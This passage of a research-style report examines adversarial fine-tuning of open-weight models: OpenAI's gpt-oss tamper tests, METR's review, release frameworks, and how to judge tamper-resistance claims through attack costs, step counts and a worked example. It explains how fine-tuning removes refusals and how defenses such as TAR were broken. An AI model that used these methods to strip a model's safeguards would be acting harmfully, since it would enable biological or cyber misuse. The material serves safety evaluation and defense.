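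There were reasons to expect a small effect. The released model never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much, since the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use or giving up too early, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in its general training.

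An attacker can also keep trying. The team extended a fitted curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They consider that many attempts practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but a deterrent for someone who has to avoid notice on a live system.

### Was the attempt strong enough?

In several ways this was a stronger attempt than most outsiders could make. The team used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. When reinforcement learning did little to improve hacking, they trained the model to imitate successful solutions from a more capable internal model and tried two ways of using repeated attempts. None of these added more than four percentage points.

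Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may still not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small, and none of the hacking challenges involved previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although earlier research had found that dividing a task among several agents can improve results.

They also didn't try to restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Their evidence that this would gain little is indirect. The closed model o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biology text as gpt-oss and was about equally capable in general, yet it did no better on biology tests. That suggests the filter removed little of the knowledge the tests measure. The comparison doesn't show what extended further training on hazardous text would do.

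The biology result at least shows that the method could uncover ability that refusals had hidden. There is no similar evidence for hacking, where fine-tuning may have changed little because the model had no hidden ability or because the training was poor at uncovering it. To tell these apart, researchers could adapt the planted-example test for image defenses. They could train a model known to be good at hacking to hide its skill, then see whether the same fine-tuning recovers it.

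### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI invited three outside reviewers to examine the method and says it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One reviewer, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent (METR, 2025).

In its review, METR could only make recommendations that were feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

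METR considers five of its six urgent requests met. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and added fine-tuning data more similar to that test. OpenAI also published more about refusals, the attacker it assumed, and the effect of additional compute.

The sixth request was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set biology thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning.

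Outsiders can't check the study's main conclusion without the thresholds. For example, every model beat the 63% baseline on the tacit-knowledge test and none beat the 80% one, so whether they count as expert depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. METR notes that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four earlier biology tests, the exception being ProtocolQA. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on the skill ProtocolQA tests, which is finding faults in laboratory procedures.

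One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would have left a major gap. Keeping the test was the more cautious choice for judging whether models had reached expert level only if OpenAI did not require a model to pass every test. If it did, failing a single imperfect test could keep a model below High. OpenAI has not published the criteria that would show which rule it used.

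OpenAI also declined to give the model several attempts and keep the best one for every test, because partial trials had suggested that the gains would be small. It rejected another proposal, to estimate how much an open model would help someone who already has closed models and needs help only when those refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little about real misuse. That is a fair answer, but it also shows a limit of the whole study, which relied mainly on such questions.

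### Little added risk, compared with what?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. The company also judged that the release would not significantly advance what people could do with open models. Wallace and colleagues say that the findings contributed to the decision to release, though they acknowledge that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability.

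The comparison with other open models was unequal, but in ways that mostly strengthen the conclusion. The team did not fine-tune the other models or, in most tests, let them search the web. With the same treatment, they might have scored higher, and gpt-oss's contribution would have looked even smaller.

The date of the comparison matters more. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and in SecureBio's tests the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher, even when DeepSeek could browse. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The estimated added risk of releasing gpt-oss fell because other companies had published their weights, although gpt-oss itself had not changed.

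A series of such comparisons can justify a large increase in risk. If each of ten releases scores two points higher than the best open model before it, each increase looks small, but together they add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Their finding on absolute risk depends on the High threshold, which OpenAI has not published.

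### Who else publishes such tests

Casper and colleagues looked for tampering tests in the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models, each from a different organization and released between January and October 2025. They found such tests only in the documentation for gpt-oss. They found none in the documentation for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are close relatives of two of the models in OpenAI's comparison, or for a separate group of image and video generators known for their use in deepfakes.

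None of the ten language-model developers reported training for tamper resistance either, though six mentioned some safety-related selection of training data. A developer may have run tests without describing them, and the survey did not assess the quality of what developers reported. It also stops in October 2025, so its finding may not hold for models released since.

In 2026, some developers described more cautious ways of releasing weights. The Chinese developer Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which describes this release, does not say whether the evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends a similar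 sequence, with monitored access and fine-tuning on the developer's own computers before a full release. With a staged release, a developer could see what customers manage to do with a model while the developer can still withdraw access.

### What the November 2026 framework recommends

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the AI safety organization Concordia AI, calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". This standard goes well beyond the practice that Casper and colleagues found. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the models whose documentation had not mentioned tampering.

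The recommended tests include fine-tuning, editing or pruning the weights, merging models, and training on another model's outputs. Auditors should have full access to the weights, and developers should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training, tools or form of release. Models that exceed the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, and requirements should be lighter for those well below the frontier.

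The authors also want developers to set lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones, partly because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else to use. Developers should fully release a model only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and its likely modified versions. Otherwise, they should restrict access, release the model in stages or withhold the weights.

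The framework describes simulated tampering as giving tighter *upper* bounds on worst-case behavior than ordinary testing with prompts. A simulation can give an upper bound on what someone could achieve with prompts alone, because changing the weights is usually a more powerful attack. But it gives only a lower bound on what a better-equipped attacker could achieve by tampering, so a developer who follows the framework would need to leave a margin above the measured score.

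The framework leaves the size of that margin and the location of the limit largely to judgment. It adopts warning levels from a companion document but recommends combining the model's capability, likely attackers, uses and society's defenses in a "holistic judgment". OpenAI gave METR much the same answer. A developer could make that judgment easier to check by publishing the limit and the required margin before running the tests.

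## How tampering differs from adversarial examples, and how to read a tamper-resistance claim

In 2024 Qi and colleagues noted that image defenses had kept failing for a decade, often after small changes to an attack, and hoped that safeguards for open-weight models would avoid this. So far, most of the safeguards that outsiders have tested have failed too. Researchers in the two fields made some of the same mistakes. But changing a model's weights gives an attacker advantages that changing an image doesn't, so some of the rules for testing image defenses need adapting.

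### The shared mistakes

Designers in both fields tested each defense mainly against the attack they had built it to stop. SEAM and TAR, for example, are meant to stop an attacker who fine-tunes the model, but Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers from both without fine-tuning.

Researchers also mistook an attack's failed search for evidence that the model was safe. Defensive distillation shrank the gradient until the attack could not make progress, and TAR made it so large that the attack overshot. Small adjustments fixed both attacks. Finally, researchers reported average results, even though an attacker would pick the best one. The first TAR paper, for example, averaged 28 attacks.

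The remedies apply whether an attacker changes weights or pixels, because they depend only on how a search works. An attacker who knows the defense can do at least as well as one who doesn't, and a larger budget can't make the best possible attack worse.

### What changes when the attacker has the weights

| Rule for testing image defenses | For weights |
|---|---|
| Design an attack for the particular defense | Unchanged |
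| Suspect the attack if more steps or more freedom make it do worse | Unchanged |
| Publish the code and the protected model | Unchanged |
| Report the worst result | Unchanged for attackers; an average suits accidental damage |
| Limit the size of the change | Limit the loss of utility and the attacker's budget instead |
| Take the worst result on each image separately | Fair only if the attacker can tell which answer is right |
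| Expect every attack to succeed if the change has no limit | Expect the attack to succeed on a comparable model without the safeguard |
| Ignore how long the attack takes | Report what it costs |

Researchers could compare defenses against adversarial examples for years because they agreed on a limit to how much an attack could change an image. Nobody can set a similar limit for weights, because the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. Rescaling can change the weights a lot without changing any output, and a few steps of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while barely changing the weights.

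Tampering is limited by the need to keep the model useful rather than by a cap on the size of the change, as with adversarial images. The defender can therefore also succeed by making tampering ruin the model, since a ruined model is no use to the attacker. Defenders of image classifiers have no equivalent, because their attacker only wants a misclassified image.

The rule about separate images needs more care with language models. An attacker can tell from a classifier's output which attack worked, but someone who asks ten tampered language models a question has to recognize the right answer. If the attacker is an expert, it is fair to count the safeguard as broken on a question when any of the ten models answers it correctly. For a novice, the accuracy of the best single model is a better measure.

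An adversarial image makes a classifier wrong about one picture, while a tampered model will answer any number of harmful questions, and whoever made it can put it online. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four groups of attackers: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources like a model developer's. Evidence that a safeguard stops the first two groups means little if a professional team can break it and publish the result, because everyone else can then download that version. People can share jailbreak prompts too, but a company that runs its own model can block a prompt once it discovers it.

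A developer cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. If OpenAI published a safer version, an attacker would keep using the old one. A safeguard therefore has to withstand attacks that researchers invent after the release, for as long as the model is good enough to be worth misusing.

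### Steps, examples and dollars

Tamper-resistance claims, unlike claims that an image classifier is robust, are usually about how much effort an attack takes. They therefore need a unit, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing measures. Some counts are of examples and others are of steps, which accounts for part of the gap between the thousands that defense papers report and the several hundred that outside testers find.

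Step counts are unreliable even when everyone uses them. In the paper that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of one Llama model until WMDP-Bio accuracy passed 60%, stopping at 510 steps if it never did. They tried five learning rates, and the table gives the average number of steps at the lowest and highest.

| Safeguard | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
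|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 10 |
| RMU (standard unlearning) | not reached in 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 66 |

A developer could truthfully report that TAR held for more than 500 steps, or that it failed after 66. Comparing it with the unprotected model is more informative. At the highest learning rate, the attack took 6.6 times as long with TAR and 2.3 times as long with RMU. These ratios are rough, partly because the unprotected model started at 48% accuracy, much closer to the target than the others.

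Rescaling a model's weights before an attack can also change how many updates the attack needs, as Rosati and colleagues showed in their later paper on information removal. They count only the updates made after such preparation, and they point out that any claim about the compute an attack needs must include the preparation.

Total computation avoids some of these problems. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token a model reads, and four more to compute the gradient:

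$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

An attacker who trains a model with 8 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, with 32 examples of 500 tokens in each step, uses 16 million tokens and about $7.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, this takes one high-end chip 32 minutes and costs about $1 at $2 an hour. (The text lengths, speed and price are illustrative.) A safeguard that forced the attacker to take ten times as many steps would add about $10 to the cost.

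Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost rises with model size. According to the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the same number of steps is a bigger obstacle with those models.

For a small model, computing is likely to be a minor part of the price. An attacker also needs data and skill, and has to pay for runs that fail. Let $D$ be the fixed cost of data and preparation, $c$ the cost of training and testing one model, and $p$ the chance that a run succeeds. If the runs are independent and the attacker stops at the first success, then

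$$\text{expected cost} = D + \frac{c}{p}$$

Computer security has long used a similar measure called the work factor, the effort needed to break a system. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, applied it to jailbreak prompts. They measured the average computation per request that an attack needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They argue that defenders don't need perfect robustness if they can make attacks take more effort than they are worth.

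Their results also show why the cheapest attack should set the figure. On one model with 4 billion parameters, extra safety training raised the computation needed from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations when another language model rewrote the prompts. With ready-made prompt templates, it rose only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion, and an attacker who cared about cost would use the templates. (The absolute figures are doubtful. By the paper's own formula, one call to the model that judges the answers takes about 32 trillion operations, more than either total for the templates.)

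The argument about price applies better to attacks that use prompts than to attacks that change a model's weights. Tampering with a model is a one-time expense, while someone who relies on prompts has to pay again for new requests. If a tampered model costs $2,500 to make and 1,000 people download it, the cost is $2.50 per user.

Making tampering harder can still be a legitimate goal. A modest increase in difficulty can be enough to prevent accidental misuse but useless against motivated attackers, so a developer should say which of these threats a claim covers.

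### What a safe's rating includes

Burglary ratings for safes are a good model for limited tamper-resistance claims. The TL-15 rating specifies 15 minutes of resistance and the permitted burglary tools, as well as other details that tamper-resistance claims often leave unspecified.

A safe's burglary rating depends on where the attack takes place and what counts as breaking in. In the standard from UL (2009), a safety-testing organization, the TL-15 test covers the door and front face. A safe that passes a test of the door and body gets a different label, TL-15X6. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* defines breaking in as opening the door or making a six-square-inch hole through the door or front, and describes the protection as "limited". The test's 15 minutes include only the time when the testers have tools on the safe.

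A tamper-resistance claim could be as specific as a safe's rating. The developer would list the permitted kinds of tampering, such as full fine-tuning and LoRA, just as the rating lists tools. The developer would also say whether the claim covers attacks on the weights, the prompts or the internal activations, which correspond to the faces of the safe. An attack would succeed if it reached a set harmfulness score while keeping the model above a stated level of utility, the equivalent of making a six-square-inch hole in the safe.

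One object can also have several ratings. US government specifications rate one class of vault door at 20 hours of one person's work against surreptitious entry, 30 minutes against covert entry and 10 minutes against forced entry. A developer could give separate tamper-resistance figures for fine-tuning and weight editing. European safe ratings combine the time an attack takes with a score for the tools it needs, which comes closer to measuring everything an attack requires than a count of fine-tuning steps does.

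The safe analogy makes tamper resistance look more useful than it is. A safe that withstands fifteen minutes of attack is useful because an alarm may bring guards before the time is up, but nobody will interrupt a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model. Opening one safe also doesn't open others of the same design, whereas a person who removes a model's safeguards can share the modified weights with anyone.

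### How to read a claim

It helps to check a claim in the following order, because a failure early on can make the later numbers meaningless.

1. Find the threat model. It should name the changes an attacker may make, the attacker's data and budget, and the result that counts as a success. Without one, the claim covers only the attacks the developer ran.
2. Check whether anyone designed an attack for this defense. Common tests make papers easier to compare, which is why Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, but they can miss a weakness peculiar to one design.
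3. See how widely the testers searched for good attack settings, including the learning rate, the data and the method of fine-tuning. If the best result is at the edge of the range they tried, the range was probably too narrow.
4. Count how many times they repeated the strongest attacks with different random seeds.
5. Look for evidence that the attack itself works. It should succeed on a comparable model without the safeguard, and more steps should not make it worse. A loss that shoots up and stays high suggests that the attack broke the model.
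6. Compare utility before the safeguard, with the safeguard, and after the attack. The tests should include written answers as well as multiple choice.
7. Look for several measures of harm. A multiple-choice test can miss knowledge that the model gives in writing, and an automated judge can give high scores to convincing nonsense. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that the cost of an attack varied by up to about five times between kinds of harm on the same model.
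8. Find the worst result among all the runs that left the model useful. If the paper gives only an average, ask for the separate scores.
9. Work out what the first success costs, including data and skilled work, and what it costs to repeat with published instructions.
10. Check whether outsiders have tested the protected model. If they had to rebuild it from a paper, a failure may be due to their version.

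Repeated runs need some arithmetic. If each run has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $k = 5$, this is 83%.

By the same reasoning, a few failed runs prove little. If all $k$ runs fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate $p$ is below $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. That limit is 45% after five failures, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty. To rule out a success rate above 5%, a tester needs 59 failures in a row, and the result applies only to the settings used in those runs.

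### A worked example

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a model with 8 billion parameters:

> Our model is tamper-resistant. After 20 fine-tuning attacks of 1,000 steps each, its average WMDP-Bio score was 28%, close to guessing, compared with 70% for the model without our safeguard. Its MMLU score fell only from 65% to 62%.

According to the appendix, every attack trained all the weights. The developer ran one attack for each combination of four datasets and five learning rates. Seventeen attacks ended at 26%. The other three, all at the lowest learning rate, ended at 38%, 42% and 44%.

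The claim has no stated limits, but the tests cover only one method of tampering and one budget. Nobody designed an attack specifically for this defense. The three best attacks all used the lowest learning rate, so a still lower one might do better. The 17 failures may have a single cause, such as training steps that were too large. With only one run per attack, nobody can tell how much the scores depend on chance.

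Now suppose an outside team obtains the model. It tries 40 combinations of settings, including LoRA and lower learning rates, then runs the best setting for full fine-tuning ten times. Three of the ten runs end above 60%. This suggests $p$ is about 0.3, which would give an attacker who makes five attempts an 83% chance of success. But with only ten runs, $p$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.65, which puts the chance for five attempts between 29% and 99%. The worst case doesn't depend on $p$. The team's best LoRA run reaches 64% on WMDP-Bio and still scores 60% on MMLU, so the attacker has a useful model.

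The team also finds problems before any attack. The safeguard has lowered the model's score in school mathematics from 74% to 58%. When the model writes out its answers to the WMDP-Bio questions instead of choosing a letter, it gets 36% right, so the safeguard left some of the knowledge accessible.

The team's 50 runs cost $100, at $2 each for training and testing. Three days of a specialist's time, at an assumed $800 a day, cost another $2,400. The first success costs about $2,500, nearly all of it for the specialist's time. Someone who copies the settings for full fine-tuning can expect to spend $2/0.3, or about $7, and someone who downloads the finished model pays nothing.

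The safeguard does have some effect. The team searches again for the settings that work best within 200 steps, and runs the best one for each method 30 times. No run scores above 40%. A version of the model with a standard unlearning method passes 60% after 40 steps. The developer could then write:

> In tests by an outside team, WMDP-Bio scores stayed at or below 40% for 200 steps of full or LoRA fine-tuning, with 32 examples per step. The team tuned the attacks to our safeguard and ran the best setting for each method 30 times. A standard unlearning method failed within 40 steps. With 1,000 steps, the team restored the score to 64% while keeping the model useful. The first success cost about $2,500, and repeating it costs a few dollars. Our safeguard lowers the school mathematics score from 74% to 58%. Even before tampering, the model answers 36% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly in writing.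 Nobody has tested weight editing, model merging or prompts that supply the missing knowledge.

The evidence supports this version of the claim, but the safeguard would mainly stop people who try a short attack and give up, since 200 steps cost about 20 cents in computing by the earlier estimate. If the developer also wanted to claim that customers won't weaken the safeguard by accident, it would have to test a representative sample of ordinary fine-tuning jobs.
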